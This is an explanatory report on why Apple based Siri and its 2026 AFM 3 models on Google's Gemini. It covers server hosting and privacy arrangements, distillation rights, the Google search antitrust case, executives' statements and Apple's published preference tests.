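AI companies normally run their models on servers they control, and customers send requests to those servers. Apple could have signed a contract forbidding the supplier to store anything, but it had argued in 2024 that outsiders can't verify such a promise, that a software update may accidentally start recording data, and that administrators often have sweeping access when something breaks. These objections would apply especially to Siri's underlying model, because Siri asks for permission before it sends a question to ChatGPT but could hardly ask before every step of its own work.

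Apple therefore wanted the models on its own servers, where it would have more control over privacy than on a commercial cloud such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, 9to5Mac reported, citing Bloomberg. A supplier could not simply install its usual system there. The servers used Apple's own chips, and Apple had written new software to run its own model on them. They ran only code that Apple had signed. Much AI software compiles new code while it runs, which the servers blocked. Anthropic and OpenAI faced some of the work of adapting their models before they had a contract, because Apple wanted versions to test, according to the Bloomberg story in The Japan Times.

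The supplier would also have had to let copies of its model's parameters leave its machines. The parameters are extremely expensive to produce, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. Apple's promise to publish its server software covers the operating system and programs but does not mention parameters, so the supplier would not have had to make its model public. But it would have depended on Apple's security to keep the parameters from being stolen.

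The supplier also would not see how people used its model. AI companies learn from failed requests and watch for misuse, but a supplier to Private Cloud Compute could do neither. If it charged per request, it would have to rely on Apple's count. Google's agreement includes at least one such restriction, a ban on training on Apple customers' requests, according to 9to5Mac.

### A 600-gigabyte model

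People who described the planned deal to Bloomberg in November 2025 said the custom Gemini model had 1.2 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the parameters alone would need about 600 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, they would need 2,400 gigabytes. Neither company has disclosed how far the model was compressed. Apple's own server model, which reportedly has 150 billion parameters, would need 75 gigabytes at 4 bits. The server also needs memory for the text it is processing.

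Apple's server chips came from its consumer devices, so its computers give a rough idea of how much its servers could hold. In October 2026, a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory went on sale for $22,299, according to MacRumors. Even that machine could not hold 600 gigabytes of parameters, so Apple would have had to split each copy of the model across several machines, which would have exchanged intermediate results for every piece of text the model wrote.

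A mixture-of-experts design does not solve this problem. Willison (2026) explains that most such models choose different sub-networks, or experts, for every token. The server can't predict which experts it will need next, so it has to keep them all ready.

Suppose a 1.2-trillion-parameter model used 5% of its parameters for each token, or 30 gigabytes at 4 bits. If the server kept the parameters in storage that delivers 10 gigabytes a second, loading a new set would take three seconds. A 200-token answer could take ten minutes if every token needed a new set. The design therefore greatly reduces computing but saves very little memory.

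Apple later found a way around this for a much smaller model that runs on its devices. According to Apple, AFM 3 Core Advanced keeps its 20 billion parameters in flash storage and loads between 1 and 4 billion of them into memory. It normally selects its experts once per prompt and only occasionally changes them while generating a response. Many of its parameters also stay in memory permanently, which leaves fewer to load.

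### From Apple's servers to Google's

The plan in November was to run Gemini on Apple's own servers, where Google would have no access, as 9to5Mac's *Here's how the Gemini-powered Siri will likely work under the hood* noted. By January 2026, that plan covered only version 10, the 1.2-trillion-parameter model, and version 11 might run on Google's servers, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*.

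In early March The Information reported that Google, at Apple's request, had looked into setting up servers in its data centres for a future Siri under Apple's privacy standards. It cited two people with knowledge of the talks, according to the opening reproduced in AInauten's *Apple Discusses Google Hosting New Siri as Need for Cloud Help Grows*.

Apple was using about 10% of Private Cloud Compute's capacity on average, and some of the servers were still in warehouses, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026). The idle servers could answer many more requests with a small model, but their chips were poorly suited to models as large as Gemini. The servers also took longer to update than others, and Apple expected demand to surge once the new Siri came out.

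According to the same report, Apple barred its AI engineers from using Google's cloud for years, and Craig Federighi repeatedly vetoed it on privacy grounds. In 2023, Google changed its security systems to Apple's satisfaction, and Apple began using Google's cloud for AI. If this account is right, Google had overcome one of Apple's main objections two years before the contest for Siri.

Reporters were less accurate about the chips. heise online's *Siri could move to Google Cloud* described a plan to use Google's Tensor chips. On 4 June, *Apple's Gemini-powered Siri might run on Nvidia's encrypted chips* (Chawake, 2026) reported that some Siri requests might go to Nvidia B200 chips in Google's cloud. Four days later, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* confirmed that the most demanding tasks would run on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

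At a press briefing that day, Apple's software vice president Sebastien Marineau-Mes said the company had wanted Nvidia's latest technology, but only if the servers' operators could not read the data. CIO Dive (2026) took the move as a sign that Apple needed computing power for heavy workloads, which fits his explanation. Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's, and InfoQ (2026) called the change "an expansion, not a migration". The companies have not disclosed how much capacity Apple uses, where it is or what it costs.

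### Did Apple keep its original requirement?

Apple said its five privacy requirements "remain exactly the same". It still controls all the Private Cloud Compute software, and its devices trust only versions that it has approved. But for the most demanding requests, Apple dropped the condition that the model run on its own hardware. That condition had been part of its talks with suppliers, and Apple had also promised users that it would process their data on "Apple silicon servers".

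Apple relies on three other companies' technology in Google's data centres. Intel's processors isolate Apple's software from the rest of the machine, Nvidia's chips protect data while processing it, and Google's Titan chip checks that the server started with unaltered software. Nvidia says its technology also lets a device check the server for tampering before sending any data, much as an iPhone does with Apple's own servers.

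The hardest problem is that another company now physically holds the machines. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in the system, so nobody can secretly add a server. For parts that could leak personal data, it requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers, so a secret weakness in one company's chip should not be enough to get past an iPhone's checks. Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

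These protections are serious, but they require users to trust more companies. For its own servers, Apple said it takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each machine, and that an outside observer monitors later checks. Its announcement about Google Cloud describes the ledger and the proof from separate manufacturers, but no such imaging. Apple also said it would phase in the protections over a summer preview, so they were incomplete at first.

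Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it sets up the servers, according to Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). The audit is of little help here because it covered the year to 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the move into Google's data centres. InfoQ reported in July that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

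Apple kept its privacy standard, at least formally, but relaxed its hardware rule, perhaps too late to help the other candidates. Anthropic and OpenAI had been negotiating over versions of their models for Apple's chips, and versions for Nvidia's chips would probably have needed less adaptation. There is no evidence that less adaptation would have lowered their prices.

### The right to train smaller models

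In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to distil smaller models. The claim came from one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement.

Apple can give Gemini tasks, collect its answers along with an account of its reasoning, and train a smaller model on both, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026). For example, given the request "Move dinner with Ana to after my flight lands", the large model might find the flight, check when it arrives, allow time for the journey from the airport and then change the calendar entry. A small model trained on many worked examples like this can learn to take the same steps, but it would learn much less from the final calendar entries alone. It will still store fewer facts than the large model, and it may copy the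 large model's mistakes.

Full access could make this training more effective. An ordinary customer generally sees the text a model returns, but someone who runs the model can also record the probability it assigned to every alternative word. A smaller model can learn from those probabilities as well as from the text. It is not known whether Apple uses them.

Letting Apple use Gemini to train smaller models may be a bigger concession for a supplier than putting the model on Apple's servers. A licence to run a model ends with the contract, but the smaller models may remain useful long afterwards, and they help the customer manage without its supplier. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* noted that Apple was paying for what Chinese AI companies allegedly do in secret. If Apple saw Gemini only as a stopgap, the right to train on its output would have been especially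 valuable.

In June, MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* noted that The Information's account closely matched what AI vice president Amar Subramanya had just said about the training of four new models. But Subramanya did not say where Gemini had been running or whether Apple's access was "complete", so those details still depend on a single anonymous source.

### The five models of June 2026

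Apple calls the third generation of its Foundation Models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The table is based on Apple's descriptions and, for the use of Gemini's outputs, on Subramanya's remarks at the briefing.

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Main work | Google's stated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Apple devices | Everyday text and image tasks | Gemini's outputs for training |
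| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, 1 to 4 billion active | Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices, dictation | Gemini's outputs for training |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Undisclosed | Apple's servers | Most server requests | Gemini's outputs for training |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Undisclosed | Apple's servers | Creating and editing images | Gemini's outputs for training |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Undisclosed | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning, multi-step tasks with apps | Cloud servers; role in the model itself unspecified |

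Google also contributed to the training of the whole family of models. Apple says it greatly expanded the first stage of training on the latest cloud TPUs, which are Google's AI chips. Apple had already trained its 2025 server model on TPUs, so it did not need to adopt Gemini to use them.

Of the five models, AFM 3 Cloud Pro has the least clear origin. According to 9to5Mac's near-transcript, Subramanya said its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models", Google's most advanced. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, but Apple has given no size. The figure comes from reports about the model planned for Apple's own servers, and Cloud Pro may be that model's successor. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* says Apple distilled all five models from Gemini, while Subramanya described only the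 other four that way. Apple says the whole family shared "a common initial foundation" but does not say whether that foundation came from Google.

Federighi wanted to dispel the idea that Siri was now Gemini under another name. "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", he said at the briefing (quoted in Welch, 2026, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*). In January, however, the companies had said Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (quoted in *Apple might use Google servers to store data*).

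Both statements can be true. A model that Google modified for Apple would be based on Gemini, but Google would not offer that version to its own customers. A separate model trained on Gemini's answers would also be consistent with Federighi's statement. His statement therefore rules out an off-the-shelf Gemini model but leaves open how much of Cloud Pro came from Google.

Some of the confusion comes from the name "Gemini", which Google uses for both its models and its assistant, as *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) explains. When Federighi said that Apple used none of the Google Assistant, he was talking about a competing product. He also said that Apple did not use the infrastructure through which Google deploys models to its customers. Cloud Pro runs on Google's machines in Google's data centres, so he presumably meant Google's system for serving its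 models.

### Did these needs favour Google?

Google develops leading models, designs AI chips and owns data centres, and Apple has used all three. Apple's documents confirm this, but they do not show that Apple chose Google for that reason. The Google Cloud plan surfaced only in January, so Apple could have considered that plan while negotiating the final contract, but probably not when it first turned to Google in August.

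Google may still have been easier to work with because it owned the data centres. If Apple had wanted to run Claude outside its own servers, it would have needed Anthropic to entrust its model to the system and a cloud company to let Apple control the software and publish details of the machines. Apple could settle both matters with Google in one negotiation. Google's chip business was less of an advantage, because Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips, which other cloud companies also offer.

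Apple's privacy rules do not seem to have excluded Anthropic, since Apple reportedly already ran custom versions of Claude on its own servers for employees. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was also discussing a custom version of its own model in June 2025, though nobody has reported that it delivered one.

It is not known whether Apple asked either company for the right to distil its models, or whether they would have agreed. If they refused, Google had a major advantage, because Apple needed small models for its phones as well as a large one for its servers. Anthropic depends on selling access to its models, so it would have had more to lose than Google by helping a customer build replacements.

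## Did the search agreement or the antitrust case favour Google?

Under a contract that predates the Gemini deal, Google pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, about twenty times the reported fee Apple pays for Gemini. In the summer of 2025 a federal judge was deciding whether to forbid Google's payments. He allowed them on 2 September, and news broke the next day that Apple would evaluate Gemini. The ruling probably made Google a safer partner, but it can't be the reason Apple turned to Google, because Apple had done so by 22 August.

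### The search agreement

When someone types a query into Safari's address bar, Google shows ads with the results and gives Apple a share of the revenue. The search agreement also covers Siri and Spotlight, so Google's search engine was part of Siri before Gemini was. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia estimated the payments at $20 billion worldwide in 2022. *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google’* (Liedtke, 2026) put them at more than $20 billion a year. About 95% of the money is profit for Apple, according to estimates cited by Quartz.

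In return Apple accepted limits on its own browser. For example, it could not pick a different default for Safari's private mode, or use Google on the iPhone and Bing on the Mac. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had used its contracts with Apple, other browser developers and Android phone makers to maintain an illegal monopoly. About half of all US search queries went through the defaults these contracts covered. Competitors received too few queries to improve their search engines, and Google's market share grew from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020.

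According to Bloomberg's *Judge Weighs Big Changes to Google, Including Breakup, AI Limits* (2025), the government wanted Mehta to ban Google's payments to Apple for ten years, and the ban would also have covered Google's AI products, including Gemini. At the closing arguments in May 2025, Mehta seemed doubtful. He thought Apple's Eddy Cue might accept less money for more choice, but not a world where "he can't get paid anything for no choice".

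### What the judge forbade and allowed

In September Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google also cannot stop partners from offering competing products, or make payment for one Google product depend on the placement of another. It must share some search data with competitors, but it keeps Chrome and Android.

Google is still allowed to pay for default placement. Judge Amit Mehta reasoned that a ban could badly hurt companies that had done nothing wrong, such as Mozilla, which feared for the survival of its Firefox browser. A ban might also have helped Google. Apple's Eddy Cue had testified that Google was still the best search engine for Apple's customers, so Apple would probably have kept it as the default, and Google would have received the same searches without paying for them. Mehta also thought that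 AI companies now had enough capital to bid against Google. He said he might reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the details on 5 December. Google had asked for looser rules for its AI products, since it had no monopoly in AI. For instance, it wanted to be able to license Google Maps only to phone makers that also distributed Gemini. The court refused, because Google could then have repeated with Gemini what it had done with search. It also rejected Google's proposal for multi-year contracts that partners could leave annually. Contracts for default placement must end after one year, so that competitors know when to bid.

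One provision of the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) names Apple. Google can pay to be the default in Safari, Siri or Spotlight, but its payment for one can't depend on what Apple chooses for another, or on its choice for a different iPhone.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Position under the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search as a default on Apple devices | Google | Allowed for a year at a time, without ties to other placements |
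| A Google AI product, such as the Gemini app, as a default | Google | Allowed within the same limits |
| A custom Gemini model inside Siri | Apple | Not addressed directly; probably outside these limits |

The last row is uncertain because of how the judgment defines a Google AI product. The definition covers software "offered by Google" that uses generative AI and whose main functions include answering general questions. Apple offers Siri, and Google supplies only a component, so the limits probably don't apply. But the definition is broader than the one Google wanted, and a lawyer could argue that the model itself is such software. According to an analysis published by Vanderbilt Law School, the Siri agreement could well survive the ruling, though nobody outside the companies knew how they had structured it.

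Apple and Google announced a "multi-year" agreement five weeks after Mehta set the one-year limit. Their lawyers presumably concluded that the limit did not apply, or that the contract did not oblige Apple to use Gemini.

### The appeals

The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years, but both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January and asked Mehta to pause some of the remedies, its vice president Mulholland announced in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states appealed on 3 February, according to Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that Google had not yet had to share any data by May, because a committee of experts had not settled the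 licence terms.

The appeal is partly about why Apple chooses Google. Google says that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The government had put more weight on the money, writing in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) that payment was "a primary consideration for Apple". Both were writing about search, but outsiders disagree in much the same way about Apple's choice of model for Siri.

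In July the government asked the appeals court to make Mehta consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). In a brief published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, eight economists, lawyers and technologists supported the government and questioned whether Google should still be allowed to pay for defaults. The court had not scheduled oral argument by 21 October, the date of the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Apple's $20 billion a year is therefore still at some risk.

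### The ruling and the evaluation agreement

Bloomberg reported on Wednesday 3 September that Apple and Google had reached their evaluation agreement that week. Monday was a public holiday and Mehta ruled on Tuesday, so the companies may well have signed on the day of the ruling or the day after. But they could hardly have negotiated the agreement that quickly, and Google had been training a model for Apple since August.

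Apple and Google may have waited for the ruling before signing. But they may have finished their work that week by chance, since Mehta had said months earlier that he expected to rule by August. An agreement to test a model carried little risk, because Apple could have withdrawn if Mehta had banned the payments. If Apple needed legal certainty, it was probably for the supply contract, which was a much bigger commitment and which the companies were still negotiating two months later.

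### Did the existing relationship make a deal easier?

The main evidence that the search agreement favoured Google is Mark Gurman's November 2025 column, in which he cited the search relationship as part of the reason Google made more financial sense than Anthropic. Apple and Google engineers had also been meeting since February about adding Gemini as a second chatbot. The two companies had been negotiating contracts worth billions for many years, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate its first big consumer deal with Apple.

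Mehta found that Google's partners usually renewed their search agreements without seriously considering an alternative. For the new Siri, however, Apple negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI before it approached Google. Google's chatbot proposal had also failed in 2024, despite the companies' long relationship, when Apple objected to the terms.

Apple and Google's familiarity with each other may have shortened the talks once Google's price was acceptable, but nobody has reported who negotiated for Apple or whether the same people negotiated the search agreement. Dated drafts of the Google and Anthropic contracts would show which points held up each negotiation. The relationship probably helped if Anthropic disputed security and liability terms for weeks and Google accepted the same terms within days, but it probably didn't matter much if the drafts differed only in price.

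### Did Google sell Gemini cheaply to protect search?

Google had a motive to supply the model for Siri. Cue told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that established search companies could not challenge Google for the Safari default, but that companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity might. The court quoted a Google planning presentation that listed chatbots among the "new AI access points" and called for new ways to bring people to Google Search. A competitor whose model ran inside Siri would have been well placed to ask for the Safari default next.

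Google could also afford a discount. If it charged Apple $500 million a year less than Anthropic wanted, the difference would equal 2.5% of what it pays Apple each year for search traffic. In August 2025 Siegler wondered whether Google might lower its price in exchange for branding, or for anonymised data to improve its models. Neither seems to have happened, since Siri doesn't carry Gemini's name and Google isn't allowed to train on Apple customers' requests.

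It is less obvious that offering Gemini cheaply would protect Google's search income. If Siri tells someone which museum is open late, that person has less reason to search the web and see Google's ads. Google loses the search whether Gemini or Claude wrote the answer. Keeping competitors out is therefore the more plausible motive, but it is weaker in Anthropic's case, because Google invests in Anthropic and would have gained something if Apple had chosen Claude.

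The judgment also makes an explicit trade risky. It defines payment to include "preferential licensing terms", so a discount on Gemini in return for the Safari default would probably fall under the one-year limit. Mehta made clear in December that the rules also apply to unwritten conditions. Google could still have set a low price in the hope of goodwill. That would not break the rules, and the motive would not appear in the contract.

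The best evidence would be the internal document in which Google's executives approved the price. It might compare the fee with Google's costs and give a reason for accepting it, such as the value of keeping OpenAI off the iPhone. Comparing the search and Gemini contracts would show only whether one depended on the other.

### Did the ruling remove a legal obstacle?

As far as the published proposals show, Apple could have bought Gemini from Google even under the strictest proposed remedies. The government wanted to ban payments from Google to Apple, but for Siri, Apple was to pay Google. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice (2025) even revised its proposal so that Apple could receive payments unrelated to search.

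The case could still have put Apple off for business reasons, since doubts about the search agreement reportedly made Google a less attractive partner at first. Siegler warned in August that if Mehta stopped the payments and Apple chose Gemini, Apple would go from receiving billions of dollars from Google to paying it billions. That would be awkward to explain to investors who expected Apple's services business to grow.

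Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the ruling a "monster win" for Apple and thought it made a larger Gemini partnership easier to imagine, according to Quartz. But he was thinking at least partly of AI companies paying Apple for a place on the iPhone, and the ruling was much more directly relevant to that kind of deal than to the one Apple made for Siri.

The ruling seems to have removed a commercial worry more than a legal barrier. The advice Apple's lawyers gave in the summer of 2025 would settle the question, but companies rarely have to disclose legal advice. A clause in the evaluation agreement that let either side withdraw after an unfavourable ruling would be almost as good as evidence.

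### Does the agreement give Google too much power?

Elon Musk objected within hours of the announcement on 12 January 2026. He called the agreement "an unreasonable concentration of power for Google" because the company also has Android and Chrome, according to PPC Land. Musk was not neutral, since he ran xAI, which competes with Google and was then suing Apple over ChatGPT. His objection may still have merit, because Google's models now power the assistants on iPhones and many Android phones, and a smaller AI company has few other ways to reach as many people.

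In 2025, a Perplexity executive testified that Motorola's contract with Google prevented it from making Perplexity the default assistant on its new phones, Bloomberg reported. Mehta's judgment now bars Google from imposing such conditions.

One reply to Musk is that AI companies still compete fiercely. Mehta found in September 2025 that no model had a lasting lead and that new companies were entering the market quickly. PPC Land pointed out that AI companies also compete for businesses, software developers and people who download a chatbot themselves. Apple had kept ChatGPT in Siri and was preparing to allow other chatbots.

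Supplying a model also gives Google much less control than owning an assistant. Apple decides what Siri does with Gemini, and Google can't use the requests to improve its own products. If Google later gained the right to show ads in Siri or to learn from its users, Musk's objection would be much stronger.

### Can Apple leave?

Olson thought Apple risked giving leverage to a competitor, since Google could raise its price at renewal or favour its own Pixel phones. PPC Land had made a similar point in January, noting that Apple would find it harder to switch than an ordinary customer because it was building its own models on Google's technology.

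The usual reply is that Apple has kept its own models and can change supplier. It still has a team that trains them, and it owns the software that connects Siri to apps and personal data. It could presumably keep the smaller models trained on Gemini's answers. Replacing the large model would be much harder, because Apple would have to find a competing model of similar quality and somewhere to run it, and accept the new supplier's price.

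Apple has leverage too, because Google wants to remain the default search engine in Safari and now has to renew that agreement every year. If Google doubled the price of Gemini, Apple could threaten to make another search engine the default. Carrying out that threat would be expensive, since Mehta expected other search engines to pay Apple less than Google does. Cue accepted in court that Google's payments had discouraged Apple from building a search engine. The same could happen with AI if Gemini were so cheap that Apple saw no need for its own large models.

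### Has any regulator examined the agreement?

It is unclear whether any regulator has investigated the agreement. In January, PPC Land suggested that the agreement might attract attention under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for very large technology platforms, but did not report an investigation.

In the United States, a competitor that thinks the agreement breaks Mehta's judgment can complain to the government or to the committee of experts that helps enforce the judgment. The committee may keep the complainant's name secret, so the public might not hear of a complaint. The government's lawyers can also inspect Google's contracts and internal records on any matter the judgment covers. Whether that includes the Siri contract depends on the definition of a Google AI product, which is unsettled.

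## What has Apple itself said about the choice?

The one reason Apple has given publicly for choosing Google is that Google's AI technology was "the most capable foundation" for Apple's own models. The phrase comes from the joint statement of 12 January 2026, and Tim Cook repeated it almost word for word to investors seventeen days later. No Apple executive is known to have given a second reason since then, or to have compared Google with another supplier.

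### The joint statement

In their four-sentence statement, which Google (2026) published on its blog, Apple and Google announced "a multi-year collaboration" and said that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be based on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. They promised a more personalised Siri within the year. They also said that Apple had made its choice "after careful evaluation" and that Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

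The statement that day confirmed several claims that had depended on unnamed sources. Apple had weighed its options and chosen Google for a multi-year agreement, and Google's technology would power Siri itself, whereas ChatGPT is a separate service alongside it. The agreement was also broader than the press had suggested. In November, Bloomberg had described a Gemini model doing part of Siri's work while Apple's models did the rest, but according to the statement, Apple's whole next generation of models would be based on Gemini.

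The companies left out most of what an outsider would want to know. They did not give a price or say who pays whom. "Most capable" implies a comparison, but they named no other candidate, so a reader can't tell whether Apple had compared Google with Anthropic and OpenAI or only with its own team. They did not say what the evaluation tested, when it took place, or which versions it covered. They called the deal "multi-year" without giving its length. They also did not say whether Apple may buy models elsewhere or whether Google may build similar ones for another phone maker.

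Google's name on the statement adds little support to the claim about capability, because the sentence reports what "Apple determined" and Google probably did not see how its competitors did in Apple's tests. Google could confirm the terms it had agreed to, but not that its technology had ranked first.

By saying that Google offered the most capable foundation, Apple implicitly admitted that its own models were less capable. Kahn and Nolan wrote the next day that the deal highlighted Apple's struggles with AI, and Cult of Mac described Apple's models as far smaller and less capable than those of its competitors.

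### A foundation and a finished assistant

A foundation, in this sense, is a model that engineers train further before customers use it. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* summarises a report by The Information, which said that Apple would fine-tune Google's models, meaning it would continue training them on its own examples. Apple would also control the apps through which people used them.

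At the June 2026 press briefing, which 9to5Mac covered, Craig Federighi described the software around the models in the finished assistant. A program called the System Orchestrator coordinates each request. It can look up the actions that apps offer, search the user's personal data, check what is on the screen, and call a model on the device or on a server. In Federighi's account, Google contributed to the models and Apple built the rest.

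A company buying a finished assistant would mainly want to know how often it completes requests correctly. A company choosing a foundation would also ask how much the model improves with further training, how well smaller models can learn from it, how many languages it handles, and how fast it runs on the available chips. Suppose model A gets 92% of Apple's test requests right as delivered and 93% after Apple trains it, while model B goes from 90% to 95%. Model B would be the better foundation because it is more accurate after training, even though A is the better assistant as delivered.

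The word "foundation" may have no special significance here. "Foundation model" is the industry's ordinary name for any large general-purpose model, and Apple had used it for its own models since 2024. Apple may simply have meant that Google's technology was the best, in which case the statement does contradict Mark Gurman's report about Claude.

### The November reports and the record since

Bloomberg published most of the reported details on 2 and 5 November 2025. The table compares them with what Apple and Google have said since.

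| Reported in November 2025 | Confirmed by the companies | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Google would supply a custom Gemini model for Siri | Apple's new models would be based on Gemini (January 2026); Apple "custom-built" five models with Google (June 2026) | How much of each model came from Google |
| Apple chose after an extensive evaluation | A "careful evaluation" | Which models Apple tested, how, and with what results |
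| Anthropic had the better model, but Google made more sense financially | Nothing | Both parts of the claim |
| Apple would pay about $1 billion a year | A multi-year agreement, with no price | The fee, who pays for computing, and the exact length |
| The model had 1.2 trillion parameters | Nothing | The size of every server model |
| The model would run on Apple's own servers | Private Cloud Compute, which now includes Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Whether Apple ever ran the 1.2-trillion-parameter model on its own servers |
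| Gemini was a stopgap until Apple's own models were ready | Apple would continue some work of its own (January 2026) | Whether and when Apple plans to replace Google's technology |

The stopgap claim has become harder to check because it is no longer obvious which models count as Apple's own. In November 2025, a replacement would have been easy to recognise because Siri would have switched from Gemini to an Apple model. But four of Apple's current models learned from Gemini's outputs. Apple could replace its largest model with a successor to one of these four and truthfully call it an Apple model, even though much of its ability came from Google.

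Gemini could be a stopgap even under a multi-year contract, since Apple could need two or three years to make its own large model good enough. Apple has not announced a new generation of models trained without Google's outputs, which would be the clearest sign that it had always meant Gemini to be temporary.

### What executives said afterwards

On the earnings call of 29 January 2026, the analyst Ben Reitzes asked how Apple had decided on Google and whether there was an opportunity to share in revenue. Cook replied, "We basically determined that Google's AI technology would provide the most capable foundation", according to 9to5Mac. MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026) reports that he also expected the collaboration to "unlock a lot of experiences" and then turned to privacy.

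Cult of Mac presents this as Cook's answer to why Apple chose Google over a competitor such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The question in 9to5Mac's version doesn't mention either company, and neither does the quoted reply, so it is weak evidence that Cook was ranking Google above Anthropic.

According to 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Gemini-powered Siri will use Private Cloud Compute*, Cook repeatedly called the arrangement a collaboration and said Apple would continue some of its own work, but Apple would not discuss the terms. Fortune (2026) described the executives' replies about AI as "canned nonanswers". Executives have reason to be careful on these calls because shareholders can sue over false statements of fact. That is less of a safeguard for the claim "most capable", which is an opinion based on tests that outsiders cannot check.

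By June Apple was giving itself more of the credit than it had in January, when the two companies said plainly that Apple's models would be based on Google's. Federighi said in the keynote, "This year we embarked on a deep collaboration with Google", in a passage quoted by the American Foundation for the Blind. He said the companies had created the new models together, using "the technologies behind" Gemini.

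At the press briefing the same day, Mike Rockwell, the head of Siri, explained the delay by saying that Apple had rebuilt Siri from the ground up, according to Christoffel (2026), in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. That explains the two-year wait, but not Apple's choice of supplier.

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, came closest to naming a criterion. He told the journalists that Apple tries to match each request to the model that gives "the best response at the lowest latency", meaning the shortest wait, but he was talking about Apple's own five models. If Apple judged suppliers the same way, it could have rejected a slightly better model because it was slower. No one has reported how fast the candidates were.

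Nobody mentions Google by name in the transcript of Apple's July earnings call published in *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026). An analyst asked whether Siri AI would make Apple invest more heavily in equipment. Cook, on his last call as chief executive, answered that Apple used both its own data centres and "some third-party cloud". He said it was still uncertain how Siri's costs would balance against any extra iCloud income.

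His successor, John Ternus, led the next call, on 2 November. *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Ternus and the finance chief, Kevan Parekh, offered few details about their plans for Siri. They expected Apple's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, to fall from 47.9% to between 45% and 46%, partly because of memory prices and the cost of expanding Siri AI. Apple did not say how much of the Siri AI cost goes to Google.

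The executives' silence is poor evidence about their reasons. Supply contracts often require both sides to keep quiet. Apple may also have to negotiate with Google again, and perhaps with Anthropic, so it would gain nothing by revealing how close the decision was.

### Apple's test of its new models

In June 2026 Apple published test results for AFM 3. Its in-house graders compared the new models' answers with those of the 2025 models and recorded which they preferred. They judged how well each answer followed instructions, whether it was true, and how it was presented. The last column of the table is the remainder, presumably cases where the grader had no preference.

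| New model and task | Preferred the new model | Preferred the older one | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |

AFM 3 Cloud handles most requests that go to a server, so its result matters most for Siri. When graders preferred one of the two text answers, they chose the new model's about 88% of the time. Apple reports an improvement in all four of its language groups, which cover 25 languages.

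The graders also scored answers one at a time. Overall satisfaction was roughly 36% higher for AFM 3 Cloud than for the 2025 server model. AFM 3 Cloud Pro scored roughly 10% higher than AFM 3 Cloud on text and 14% higher on mathematics.

Apple published these relative gains but not the underlying scores. Together, the two gains multiply the original score by about 1.5 (1.36 times 1.10). If satisfaction is a percentage and Apple used comparable prompts throughout, the 2025 model scored at most about 67%, because a higher score would put Cloud Pro above 100%. A ceiling of about 67% fits with Apple's decision to look for help.

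Apple does not say how many prompts the test used or whether the graders knew which model had written which answer, and its own staff may have been inclined to favour the new work. Such a bias could explain a small lead but is unlikely to explain 64.7% against 8.7%, so the new models are almost certainly much better than the old ones.

Apple compared the new models only with its own older ones, so this doesn't show that Gemini was a better choice than Claude or an OpenAI model. If Apple had trained AFM 3 Cloud on Claude's answers instead, graders might have preferred it on 55% of the prompts, or on 75%. Apple's older models were weak enough that a different supplier could also have produced impressive progress.

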